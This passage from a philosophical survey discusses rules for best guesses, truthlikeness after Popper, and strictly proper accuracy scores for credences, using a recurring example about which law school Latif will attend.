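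Judgments about irrelevant cells also differ. Dorst and Mandelkern expect that more people would guess "Yale or Harvard" instead of "Yale" if 32 schools with a 1% chance each replaced Stanford and NYU, because the two leading schools would stand out more. Skipper describes a tournament in which Woods has a 50% chance of winning, Mickelson 40% and a third professional 10%. The third player withdraws, and a hundred amateurs with a 0.1% chance each replace him. Skipper thinks it would be odd for someone who had guessed "Woods" to switch to "Woods or Mickelson" on hearing this, but he admits that others may not share this intuition.

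Neither rule solves the problem of Yale's two starting dates. If the friend lists them as separate cells, Harvard and Stanford are each more probable than Yale on either date, so Filtering forbids the guess "Yale". Levi could give the two cells less weight, but these rules give all cells equal weight. Dorst and Mandelkern can only reply that context determines which question people are discussing, and that nobody who asks where Latif will go is asking about dates.

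### Guessing without a utility function

The choice between these formulas matters less if we only want to know which guesses are permissible. In *Better permissible guesses*, Linnemann and Azhar (2024) answer this without assigning a utility to guesses. They compare guesses by probability and by specificity, which can be any measure that rises as a guess leaves fewer cells open. A guess is permissible if no other guess is at least as good in both respects and better in one. Economists call the set of such options a Pareto front.

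The front consists of the most probable guess of each size. For Latif, these are again the four natural answers. "Harvard" is not among them because "Yale" is equally specific and more probable. "Not Yale" is also excluded, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" leaves open the same number of schools and is more probable.

The account satisfies all five constraints, but it assumes Fit by considering only disjunctions of cells, whereas Dorst and Mandelkern derive it. As long as every cell has some probability, the two accounts permit the same guesses, so J isn't needed to determine which guesses are permissible. However, a person's J gives a complete ranking of guesses, which the Pareto front does not. For example, "Stanford or NYU" is more probable than "Harvard" (0.32 versus 0.30) but less informative, so the Pareto front doesn't rank one above the other.

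Linnemann and Azhar also do not identify a single best guess on the front. They suggest that a guesser could consider how much probability she would lose by being more specific and stop when the loss became too great, but what counts as too great depends on her and the context. Their account includes "Ajax or Benji" in the race where Benji has 26% and Cody 24%, so they can't use it to explain why that guess seems odd.

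The comparison also extends to guesses that a person makes with different credences. In a five-horse race in which every horse has about a 20% chance of winning, the most probable pair might have a probability of only 0.42. If the person learned that Ajax had a 90% chance and Benji 4%, "Ajax or Benji" would have a probability of 0.94. This guess would be better than the first pair because it is just as specific and much more likely to be true.

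People can sometimes improve their credences without new evidence by breaking a question into parts. Linnemann and Azhar use a problem associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi, which is to estimate how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. A first guess might be anywhere from 10 to 10,000. Suppose the guesser knows that the city has about 3 million people. She estimates that there are four people to a household, one household in 50 has a piano, and each piano needs three tunings a year. This gives 15,000 pianos and 45,000 tunings a year. If a tuner does three a day for 150 days a year, the city needs 100 tuners. Even if this is wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the range from 10 to 1,000 excludes about nine tenths of the numbers she started with.

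### Can someone guess "Yale" and "not Yale"?

Question Sensitivity allows the friend to make contradictory guesses with the same credences and the same J. At J = 12, the best answer to "Where will Latif go?" is "Yale", but the best answer to "Will Latif go to Yale?" is "no". Teague argues in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* that these guesses are incoherent. "Yale" answers both questions, so someone who gives it in reply to the first has already taken a view on the second.

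Holguín, like Dorst and Mandelkern, replies that a guess always answers a particular question, so the two do not conflict. Dorst and Mandelkern add that someone who has just answered "Yale" will naturally say "yes" if we then ask whether he will go there, because she still has the first question in mind.

Teague doesn't think this reply works when both questions belong to one inquiry. A detective who can't work out who committed a murder may first ask whether the butler did it. Teague calls this strategy "Divide and Conquer" and thinks it makes sense only if the answer to the smaller question limits the answers to the larger one. He also points out that it sounds wrong to say "My best guess is that Latif won't go to Yale, but I wonder which of the four schools, Yale included, he will go to". The speaker mentions both questions, so we can't explain the oddness by supposing she overlooked the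 difference between them.

Teague therefore suggests that a guess about a question should be compatible with guesses about its parts. This requirement is hard to meet because the natural guess about each school separately is "no", and these four guesses together rule out every school, as in the lottery paradox. To meet it, the friend would have to guess "yes" about Yale, whose probability is 0.38, or decline to guess about some of the schools.

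Levi's inquirer updates after each question, but doing so does not help here, because a guess is not evidence. The same point weakens the argument from Divide and Conquer. The detective can cross the butler off her list if she learns that he was abroad, but not if she merely guesses that he is innocent. Teague's example of a sentence that sounds wrong is harder to dismiss. He accepts the judgments that support Filtering and offers no solution to the puzzle.

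### Is belief a best guess?

The puzzle is more serious if a belief is a kind of guess. Holguín argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. He sees strong reasons to regard thinking and believing as the same attitude, since it sounds incoherent to say "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is."

Holguín's main evidence comes from lotteries. Suppose Ann has 48 of 100 tickets and 52 other people have one each. If someone asks who you think will win, "Ann" is a reasonable answer, though she will probably lose. It is still reasonable if she has 10 of 1,000 tickets and 990 other people have one each, which gives her a 1% chance. He concludes that a person can rationally think something while having an arbitrarily low credence in it. He allows that "I don't know" is also a reasonable answer.

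One objection is that the question presupposes that you think someone will win, and that you name Ann only to be cooperative. Holguín replies that people do not cooperate in this way when asked "Who are you sure will win?", where the natural answer is "No one".

Dorst and Mandelkern adopt the view that people believe whatever follows from their best guess about a question. Their rule explains why beliefs can be improbable, and why someone may reasonably think that Latif will go to Yale but not that he will go to Harvard. The view also makes beliefs about a single question consistent and closed under entailment, as Levi wanted. But it allows the friend to believe both "Yale" and "not Yale" in answer to different questions, which seems worse than guessing both.

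In *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, Clarke (2022) criticizes the linguistic evidence that belief is weak. "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds acceptable, which seems to show that belief doesn't require being sure. But people often use "I believe" and "I think" to qualify a claim about the weather, not to report a state of mind. Clarke argues that such a sentence can sound acceptable even if the speaker does not literally believe that it is raining, because listeners respond to what she implies. He is also unconvinced by the evidence from lotteries, since many people are somewhat reluctant to say that they believe a ticket will lose.

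Clarke points out that even if "think" and "believe" refer to a weak attitude, English has other ordinary expressions for attributing belief, and these behave differently in the linguistic tests that are supposed to show that belief is weak. He defends the more traditional view that believing something requires the same evidence as asserting it. He is responding to the arguments for weak belief and does not claim to have proved that belief is strong.

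The link between belief and assertion would make belief strong only if assertion required strong evidence, and Dorst and Mandelkern doubt that it does. People say things like "He'll end up at Yale" without being certain. But someone with these credences would not say "He'll end up at Harvard or Stanford", so ordinary statements seem to obey Filtering, as guesses do. Dorst and Mandelkern allow that there may also be a stricter kind of assertion that requires certainty, and a stronger kind of belief.

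*Thinking and being sure* (Goodman and Holguín 2022) distinguishes what people think from what they are sure of and argues that the two relate to action differently. In these terms, Levi's rule is about what to become sure of, and the rules for guessing are about what to think.

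## Is a precise error worse than a vague one?

Levi's rule and the rules for guessing also treat false answers differently. Suppose that Latif goes to Stanford, after one friend has guessed "Yale" and another has guessed "Yale or Harvard". Both were wrong, but the first was more specific. Whether that makes her error worse depends on the scoring rule:

| Rule | "Yale" | "Yale or Harvard" | Worse error |
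|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel | −0.75 | −0.50 | "Yale" |
| Levi | −q/4 | −q/2 | "Yale or Harvard" |
| Dorst and Mandelkern | 0 | 0 | Neither |

When an answer is false, Hempel subtracts the answer's content from its score, Levi still gives credit for the content, and Dorst and Mandelkern ignore it. "Yale" has more content than "Yale or Harvard", so if both are false, "Yale" scores lower on Hempel's measure, higher on Levi's, and the same on Dorst and Mandelkern's.

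These rules encourage different behaviour. The next table shows what a friend gains or loses by narrowing "Yale or Harvard" to "Yale", with q at 1 and J at 4:

| Latif goes to | Hempel | Levi | Dorst and Mandelkern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.83 |
| Harvard | −1.25 | −0.75 | −2 |
| Stanford or NYU | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, she is wrong either way. Hempel's measure penalizes the extra precision, so the more she suspects that he will go to neither school, the more reason she has to stay vague. Levi's rule rewards the extra precision, so only her credence in Harvard counts against narrowing her answer. On Dorst and Mandelkern's rule, the last row makes no difference, so she only has to compare her credences in Yale and Harvard. If someone had to choose among answers she knew to be false, Hempel's measure would rank the vaguest highest, Levi's rule would rank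 the most precise highest, and Dorst and Mandelkern's rule would rank them all equally.

Levi's view of errors is easier to defend than it first appears. Both friends wrongly excluded Stanford and rightly excluded NYU, but the friend who said "Yale" also rightly excluded Harvard.

All three rules ignore how far a false answer is from the truth. With equal cells, "Yale" and "NYU" get the same score if Latif goes to Stanford. That seems fair for law schools, but not for numbers. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine" is nearly right and "nine billion" is absurd, but both would get the same score as answers to one question.

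### Popper's definition of truthlikeness

Philosophers call a claim's closeness to the whole truth its truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) credits Popper with the first serious attempt to define it. His early work described scientific progress as the refutation of one theory after another, but did not explain how a series of false theories could get closer to the truth. According to Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016), which quotes him, Popper wanted a definition so that he could say Einstein's theory of gravity may not be true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

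Popper called a claim's true consequences its truth content and its false consequences its falsity content. On his definition, claim A is closer to the truth than claim B if A has more truth content without any additional falsity content, or less falsity content without losing any truth content. One claim has more content of either kind than another if it has all of the other's consequences of that kind and at least one further one.

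The definition works well for true claims. They have no false consequences, so the stronger of two true claims is closer to the truth. If Latif goes to Stanford, "Stanford" is closer than "Stanford or NYU", which is closer than "somewhere".

Suppose someone went to Stanford, and two friends guess which of four schools it was. One says "Yale" and the other says "Yale or Harvard". If an answer can name one or more of the schools, "Yale" entails the eight answers that include Yale. Four of these are true because they also include Stanford, and the other four are false. "Yale or Harvard" entails only four answers, two true and two false. "Yale" therefore has more truth content but also more falsity content, so Popper's definition of verisimilitude does not rank either guess as closer to the truth.

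### The proof by Miller and Tichý

In 1974, David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false claim is closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the proof in two parts. Let A and B be false claims, and let f be a falsehood that A entails.

1. Suppose A entails a truth, a, that B does not. Then A entails "a and f", which is false because f is false. B does not entail "a and f", because it would then entail a. So A also has a false consequence that B lacks.
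2. Suppose B entails a falsehood, g, that A does not. Then B entails "either f is false or g is true", which is true because f is false. A does not entail this, because A entails f, and the two together would entail g. So B also has a true consequence that A lacks.

The first part shows that if A has more truth content than B, it also has more falsity content. The second shows that if A has less falsity content than B, it also has less truth content.

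The friends' guesses illustrate both parts. "Yale" entails the truth "not Harvard" and the falsehood "not Stanford", so it also entails the falsehood "neither Harvard nor Stanford", which "Yale or Harvard" does not entail. Narrowing "Yale or Harvard" to "Yale" also adds the false consequence "Yale", and with it the true consequence "Yale or Stanford".

Oddie (1986) notes in *Popper on Truthlikeness* that Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version of the result in 1970 but had not published it. Popper accepted the criticism, by his own account within minutes.

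Another unwelcome result of the definition is that no false theory can be closer to the truth than a tautology, because a false theory always has some false consequences and a tautology has none. Newton's theory would be no closer to the truth than the statement that the theory is either true or false.

One way out is to compare truth content alone. "Yale" is then closer to the truth than "Yale or Harvard", as on Levi's rule. But then strengthening a false claim in any way also brings it closer to the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Critics call this the child's play objection, because anyone could improve a refuted theory by adding an arbitrary claim to it. Levi can ignore the green cheese if the question is only about the number of planets, but even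 within a single question, his rule gives a false answer a higher score for each additional cell it rules out.

Other philosophers keep both kinds of content but count only some of a claim's consequences, because the proof relies on artificial ones such as "either f is false or g is true". Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner count only consequences equivalent to disjunctions of basic statements or their negations. Their original definition ranks many pairs of false claims, but it puts no false claim above a tautology. They later added numerical weights to deal with this.

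### Distance from the truth

Tichý also proposed a different approach in 1974, based on how similar the possibilities are to one another. His example describes the weather as hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. The distance between two possibilities is the number of features on which they differ. If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is at distance 1, "cold, dry and windy" at distance 2, and "cold, dry and still" at distance 3. Popper's definition cannot rank these three false forecasts.

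A less specific claim leaves several possibilities open, so a measure has to combine their distances from the truth. Tichý and the philosopher Graham Oddie take the average. Ilkka Niiniluoto combines the distance of the nearest possibility with the sum of all the distances. The nearest distance shows how close the claim is to being true, and the sum grows as the claim leaves more possibilities open, especially distant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his measure by giving each part a weight of one half.

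Suppose someone asks how many law schools Latif applied to. Everyone knows that the number is between 1 and 20, and the correct answer is 8. A lower figure means that an answer is closer to the truth:

| Answer | True? | Nearest | Sum | Average | Half nearest plus half sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 or 10 | No | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 to 15 | Yes | 0 | 34 | 3.1 | 17 |
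| 19 or 20 | No | 11 | 23 | 11.5 | 17 |
| 20 | No | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

On both measures, the false answer "9" is closer to the truth than the true answer "5 to 15". None of the three earlier rules can give this result. With equal cells, Hempel's measure gives −0.95 to "9" and +0.45 to "5 to 15". Dorst and Mandelkern give 0 to "9" and at least 1 to "5 to 15". Levi explicitly ruled out such a result by requiring that no error be more valuable than a truth.

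If we score errors by their average distance from the truth, a precise error can be better or worse than a vague one, depending on which possibilities it leaves out. "9" is closer to the truth than "9 or 10" because it leaves out the more distant number, but "10" is further away because it leaves out the nearer one. If we treat every pair of law schools as equally far apart and Latif goes to Stanford, the average gives "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" the same score. Dorst and Mandelkern also score them equally. Niiniluoto's measure and Levi's both make "Yale" the better error.

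Both measures also give results that are hard to accept. On Niiniluoto's measure with equal weights, the wildly wrong answer "20" is closer to the truth than the true answer "5 to 15". This happens because the sum grows much larger than the nearest distance when a question has many cells. Dividing each part by the largest value it can take corrects this, and the distances from the truth become 0.05 for "9", 0.16 for "5 to 15" and 0.56 for "20". But "20" still comes out slightly closer to the truth than "19 or 20", although 19 is nearer the true number. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a weather example of the same problem, in which "cold, dry and still" comes out closer than "cold and dry".

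Judging claims by their average distance from the truth can make a stronger truth worse than a weaker one. If the correct number is 8, "8, or anything from 10 to 20" has an average distance of 6.4, while "8, or anything from 17 to 20" has 8.4. Popper thought that the stronger of two truths must be closer to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues against him that the false claim "17 to 20" is clearly further from the truth than "10 to 20", and that it would be strange if adding the correct number to both claims reversed their order. The argument is persuasive, but averaging can reverse the order in other cases. "20" is further from the truth than "10 to 20", yet "8 or 20" has an average distance of only 6, less than the 6.4 for "8, or anything from 10 to 20", because the correct number is one of only two numbers the claim allows.

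### Choosing an answer by expected truthlikeness

A person who does not know the truth can't calculate how far an answer is from it. Some critics have concluded that truthlikeness is useless, because anyone who could measure it would already know the truth. But people often estimate quantities they cannot observe, such as the bias of a coin. Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that we estimate truthlikeness in the same way, by calculating its expected value. In terms of distance, the formula is

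expected distance of A = the sum, over all cells C, of P(C) × the distance of A from the truth if C is true.

As a rule for choosing answers, it recommends the one with the lowest expected distance. If all four law schools are at distance 1 from one another, the average measure gives the natural answers these values:

- Yale: 0.62
- Yale or Harvard: 0.66
- Yale, Harvard or Stanford: 0.71
- Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU: 0.75

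"Yale" is the best answer, even though Levi's rule never selects it in a single application. But the average measure can never make a vague answer better than every precise one, because the expected distance of a disjunction is the average of the expected distances of its cells, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Even someone with very poor evidence would have no reason to prefer a vague answer, though it could tie with the best precise one.

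Niiniluoto's measure does allow a trade-off. Let v be the weight on the sum, which leaves 1 − v for the nearest distance. With all schools at distance 1, an answer that leaves c schools open has these distances:

- If true: v(c − 1), because the nearest school is the correct one and the other c − 1 are wrong.
- If false: (1 − v) + vc, because all c schools are wrong.

The second is exactly 1 more than the first, so the expected distance is (1 − v) + vc − P. To minimize it, we maximize P − vc. Since M is c/4 for the four schools, this equals P − qM with q = 4v. So when all errors are equally distant, Niiniluoto's measure selects the same answers as Levi's rule. With v at 0.15 the best answer is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", and with v at 0.25 it is "Yale or Harvard".

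If v is above 0.30, the best answer is "Yale", which Levi's limit on q excludes. Niiniluoto's measure doesn't need that limit to exclude contradictions. A contradiction leaves no possibility open, so it has no nearest one, and the measure doesn't apply to it. In *Content and likeness definitions of truthlikeness*, Niiniluoto (2003) agrees with a critic that his theory can order claims by either content or likeness.

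A claim can be highly probable but have low expected truthlikeness, or the reverse. The claim that something is "somewhere" is certain to be true but is not close to the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* adds that a claim with a probability of zero can have higher expected truthlikeness than some claims we know to be true. For example, we know there are eight planets, so the claim that there are seven is certainly false, but it is close to the truth.

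This creates a problem if the rule is supposed to tell people what to accept. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow will have exactly two of the features hot, rainy and windy, and considers the three combinations equally likely. If she predicts one of them, she has a one in three chance of being completely right and a two in three chance of getting two features wrong, so her expected distance is 4/3. If she predicts "hot, rainy and windy", she will certainly get exactly one feature wrong, so her expected distance is 1. The answer with the lowest expected distance is therefore one she knows is false. It may be a reasonable compromise if she wants to keep errors small, but she can't sincerely accept it as true. Levi's rule would never select it, because its probability is zero.

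Learning a truth can also take someone further from the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets. If she learns that there are more than 7, which is true, she will conclude that there are 100.

### Does closeness depend on how we describe things?

Miller objected that measures of distance depend on the language we use. We could describe the same weather with two invented words, "minnesotan", which means hot if and only if rainy, and "arizonan", which means hot if and only if windy. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, it is also minnesotan and arizonan. Translating the forecasts reverses their order:

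| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy and windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan and arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

We can't dismiss the new words merely because we defined them in terms of the old ones. Someone who grew up with "minnesotan" could define "rainy" as hot if and only if minnesotan.

One reply is that some properties are more fundamental than others, and that we should use the more fundamental ones to measure distance from the truth. Rain is a genuine feature of the world, while "minnesotan" is an artificial combination. A critic may answer that we often don't know which properties are fundamental, so we couldn't estimate truthlikeness. But we might have evidence about that too, such as which properties enter into causal relations.

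Tichý replied differently, denying that the two languages describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility's identity depends partly on how near it is to other possibilities. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth in the first language, while its supposed translation is three steps away, so the two cannot mean the same thing. This removes the contradiction, but it has the serious drawback that two groups of forecasters could respond to the same weather in corresponding ways, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Unless one language is better than the other, we could not say which group had done better.

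Even for numbers, the right way to measure distance from the truth is not always obvious. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, considers someone who guesses how many dollars Bob received, when the answer is 8. By subtraction, 4 is closer than 16, but by ratio they are equally wrong, because they are half and double the correct figure. In another example, a house contains 90 legs, and everyone in it has two. The guess "94" seems better than "91", although it is further away, because the number of legs must be even.

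These examples are less damaging to an account of guessing than to a general theory of scientific progress, because the person who asks a question can say which errors matter to her, just as she can decide which cells to distinguish. If she wants to know where to visit Latif and he goes to NYU, "Yale" is a smaller error than "Stanford", which is on the other side of the country. If she wants to know which degree he will have, the two errors may be equally bad. But the score then depends on her choice of which errors matter, as well as on the cells and the weight on content.

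### Can accuracy scores reward closeness?

The same conflict arises when people report credences instead of accepting an answer. Many philosophers want scores for credences to be strictly proper, which means a person always expects the best score from reporting her actual credences. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019), Oddie argues that such scores cannot also respect closeness to the truth.

Suppose that it is hot and rainy. One person is certain that it is hot and dry. Another splits her credence equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Both possibilities are one step from the truth. Oddie's principle of Proximity says that someone should not become less accurate by moving all her credence to whichever of the possibilities she leaves open is closest to the truth. The second person could do this by moving all her credence to "hot and dry", which would give her the same credences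 as the first. Proximity therefore implies that the first person is at least as accurate as the second.

The second person tends to do better under proper scores. Under Oddie's assumptions, a credence of one half in a claim gets less than half the penalty of being certain and wrong about it. The first person is completely wrong about "hot and dry" and completely right about "cold and rainy", while the second is half wrong about both and so gets a smaller total penalty. Giving no weight to such claims could avoid this result, but Oddie proves that doing so violates his principles in other ways. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, someone certain of "hot and dry" gets a penalty of 0.53. Someone who divides her credence equally among all three false possibilities gets only about 0.35, even though one of those possibilities is wrong about both features.

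The proof assumes that the total penalty is a weighted sum of penalties for separate claims, including disjunctions, and that each of these penalties is finite. Scores that allow infinite penalties still violate Proximity. Oddie leaves open whether a score that is not a sum could satisfy both requirements, but he doubts it.

Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, argues against Oddie that a proper measure of accuracy can take closeness to the truth into account. *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2019) also responds to Oddie and defends scores that depend on how a person distributes her credence among the false possibilities. But according to *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, Schoenfield's measures are strictly proper only in some artificial cases. The note proposes a stronger condition on closeness, called Proxvexity, and presents a theorem intended to improve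 on her result.

Mărginean tries to block Oddie's proof by scoring only the cells of a question, not their disjunctions, and by choosing the weights after the truth is known. In the example with two weather features, he gives no weight to the two possibilities one step from the truth and some weight to the one two steps away. Certainty in "hot and dry" is then penalized no more than splitting one's credence between the two nearer possibilities.

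But weights that depend on the truth can make a score improper. Suppose the true possibility and the most distant one get equal weight, and a person has a credence of 0.7 in "hot and rainy" and 0.1 in each of the others. With squared errors, she would expect a slightly lower penalty if she reported 0.8 for "hot and rainy", 0.05 for each of the two near misses, and 0.1 for "cold and dry". Mărginean's weights therefore satisfy Proximity for the two near misses but give her a reason to misreport her credences.

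## Is the trade-off still needed when belief comes in degrees?

Someone who has to give a single answer about Latif leaves out some of what she knows. "Yale or Harvard" doesn't convey that she thinks Yale more likely than Harvard, or that she gives Stanford a one in five chance. She could keep this information by accepting nothing and reporting her four credences, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do. Many epistemic utility theorists now evaluate credences instead of accepted claims. Their scores penalize both saying too little and claiming too much, without a separate weight, such as Levi's q, on content.

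### From true beliefs to accurate credences

Much of this work builds on Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). Joyce starts from the Norm of Truth, which holds that people should strike the best balance between believing truths and believing falsehoods. Under this norm, a full belief is either right or wrong, and all mistakes are equally bad. Joyce points out that the norm does not specify the best balance. Followers of Popper who want bold conjectures will stress gaining truths, and more cautious people will stress avoiding errors.

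He proposes a different norm for credences, based on how close they are to the truth. A credence in a true claim is more accurate the nearer it is to 1, and a credence in a false claim the nearer it is to 0. Under this norm, people should aim for credences that they expect to be at least as accurate as any alternative.

Joyce wanted to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability. The usual explanation was that a bookmaker could exploit anyone whose credences did not, but he wanted a reason based on accuracy instead of money. He illustrates an earlier argument of this kind, by Bruno de Finetti, with someone who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. Her average squared error is 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1 as the laws of probability require, those errors would be 0.09 and 0.49, so she would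 be more accurate either way.

In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the approach to changes of credence. They argued that a person who wants to maximize expected accuracy should plan to update by conditionalization, the standard rule for responding to evidence. For example, if Latif's friend learns that Latif has turned down NYU, she should divide her other credences by 0.88, which raises her credence in Yale from 0.38 to 0.43.

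### The Brier score for the four schools

The meteorologist George Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950 as a way to assess weather forecasts. For each cell of a question, we take the difference between the person's credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for the true cell and 0 for the others. We then square the differences and add them up. (Some authors divide the total by the number of claims.) Lower scores are better. If Latif goes to Yale, the friend's score is

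0.62² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.12² = 0.529.

The table compares her honest credences with two other reports she could make, a flat one that gives each school 0.25 and one that expresses certainty in Yale:

| Latif goes to | Honest | Flat | Certain of Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.529 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Harvard | 0.689 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Stanford | 0.889 | 0.75 | 2 |
| NYU | 1.049 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 0.711 | 0.75 | 1.24 |

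The last row shows expected losses calculated from the friend's own credences. The honest report has the lowest expected loss of the three. The flat report does worse because it leaves out what she knows about the schools' popularity, and the certain one does worse because it goes far beyond what she knows.

No other report would do better. Let p be her credence in a school and r the credence she reports. Expanding the squares gives

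expected loss = (1 − the sum of p²) + the sum of (r − p)².

The first part is 0.711 whatever she reports. The second part is zero if she reports her actual credences and positive otherwise. It is 0.039 for the flat report and 0.529 for certainty in Yale. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that whatever a person's credences are, she expects a better score from reporting them than from reporting anything else.

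Other natural measures of closeness lack this property. Suppose we add up the absolute differences instead of their squares. The expected loss is then 1.42 for the honest report and 1.24 for certainty in Yale. A report that gives all four schools a credence of 0 does even better, with a loss of exactly 1 wherever Latif goes, even though the friend knows that Latif will go to one of them. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) gives a similar example with three coloured balls. He finds it hard to see how reflection on accuracy alone could exclude such a measure.

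The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a later argument by Joyce that might help. Any set of probabilities could be the objective chances of some process. A person who knew those chances, and nothing else relevant, would have to adopt them as her credences, so no good score should make other credences look at least as good to her. Alan Hájek objects that claims about the chances themselves may not have chances. His objection could extend to claims in ethics and mathematics, but it has less force for a question about law schools.

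Even a strictly proper score rewards informativeness only relative to a fixed question. If we ask the friend only whether Latif will go to Yale, her expected loss over the two cells is 2 × 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.47. If we ask whether he will go to any of the four schools, she is certain of the answer and loses nothing. So if she could choose the question, she could improve her score by choosing an easier one. Dividing her total loss by the number of cells would not prevent this, because she could lower her average by adding schools Latif never applied to.

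### A score as an average over decisions

Levinstein justifies strictly proper scores by their connection with practical decisions, using a theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989. In the earlier umbrella example, the person would lose 2 units of utility by carrying the umbrella needlessly and 6 by getting soaked without it, so she should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. Many decisions have such a cutoff, t. If we scale the two losses to add up to 1, the loss is t for acting on a false claim and 1 − t for failing to act on a true one.

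Now suppose that she has a credence of x in the claim but does not yet know which decision she will face. She considers every cutoff between 0 and 1 equally likely and expects the stakes to be the same for each. We can calculate her average loss for each outcome:

- If the claim is true, she loses 1 − t whenever the cutoff is above x. The average is (1 − x)²/2.
- If the claim is false, she loses t whenever the cutoff is below x. The average is x²/2.

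These are the squared errors of the Brier score, divided by two. Measured this way, a credence's inaccuracy is the average loss from using it to make decisions. If the friend used the flat credence of 0.25 for Yale instead of her own 0.38, she would choose differently only when the cutoff lay between the two. The expected loss from the switch is 0.13²/2, or about 0.008.

Schervish's theorem covers other expectations about future decisions too. Any weighting that gives some importance to every range of cutoffs produces a strictly proper score, and the method yields every proper score except some uninteresting ones. Caring most about decisions with cutoffs near 0 or 1 gives the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the person's credence in the truth. Caring most about cutoffs near 0.5 gives the spherical score.

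Levinstein thinks that real people need different scores for different claims. Whether his house has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of burning down next year affects how much he will pay for insurance, so small differences near zero matter. For rain, roughly all that matters is whether it is more likely than not, and he doubts that any of his decisions depends on whether his credence is above or below 0.05.

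This is a good explanation of why a bland credence is worse than an informed one, but it no longer keeps epistemic value separate from practical value. Levinstein accepts this, and calls accuracy epistemic only in the derivative sense that we can assess it before knowing which decisions a person will face.

### Do James's two aims still matter?

People may reasonably use different strictly proper scores, and some philosophers think this vindicates James. In *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, Horowitz discusses a case adapted from Thomas Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truths and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly suggests that both may be rational, much as one diner may rationally order chips because she likes salt and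 another may order ice cream because he likes sugar.

Horowitz argues that the comparison fails. A diner with the other's tastes ought to order the other's dish. But if the person with a credence of 0.7 switched to any other strictly proper score, she would still expect 0.7 to score best. Before the evidence came in, she would also have expected updating by conditionalization to score best, whichever such score she used. So if the two people differ afterwards, the difference must come from their starting credences and not from how they value truth and error.

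Different scores do lead to different choices if a person cannot keep her own credence. Horowitz discusses an example from Sarah Moss in which an evil scientist will change someone's credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets her choose. The options are equally bad on the Brier score, since both are 0.1 away from her credence. But 0.6 does better on the logarithmic score, and 0.8 does better on the spherical score. Horowitz replies that ordinary disagreements about elections do not restrict people's options in this way. She also thinks that neither option is fully rational, because rationality can require a credence that a person cannot have.

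Another way to defend James would be to allow scores that are not strictly proper. If the evidence supported a credence of 0.65, a bold person could then raise hers to 0.7 and a cautious person could lower hers to 0.6. Horowitz thinks this amounts to going beyond the evidence, which James might have welcomed but most contemporary defenders of his argument want to avoid. It would also leave people with credences they regard as less accurate than some alternative. Following David Lewis, she compares this to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also recommends a rival magazine that prefers another, so a reader who trusts the first magazine cannot follow all of its advice.

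Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, accepts Horowitz's point about scores but argues that attitudes to risk can guide a person's choice of first credences. She cannot use expected scores to make this choice, because she needs credences to calculate them. He proposes that she use a rule that generalizes the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes. After that, she should maximize expected epistemic utility and update by conditionalization.

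Suppose someone with no evidence about a claim applies the original Hurwicz criterion to the Brier score, with a weight of b on the best outcome and 1 − b on the worst. Let x be the higher of her credences in the claim and its negation. Her loss is 2(1 − x)² at best and 2x² at worst, and the weighted average is lowest when x equals b, provided that b is at least one half. A person with b at 0.7 may therefore start with a credence of 0.7 in either the claim or its negation, while a person with b at 0.5 or less should start at 0.5. Their different attitudes to risk can leave them with different credences even when they have the same evidence. If both get evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true, a starting credence of 0.7 in the claim rises to 0.82 and one of 0.5 rises to 0.67.

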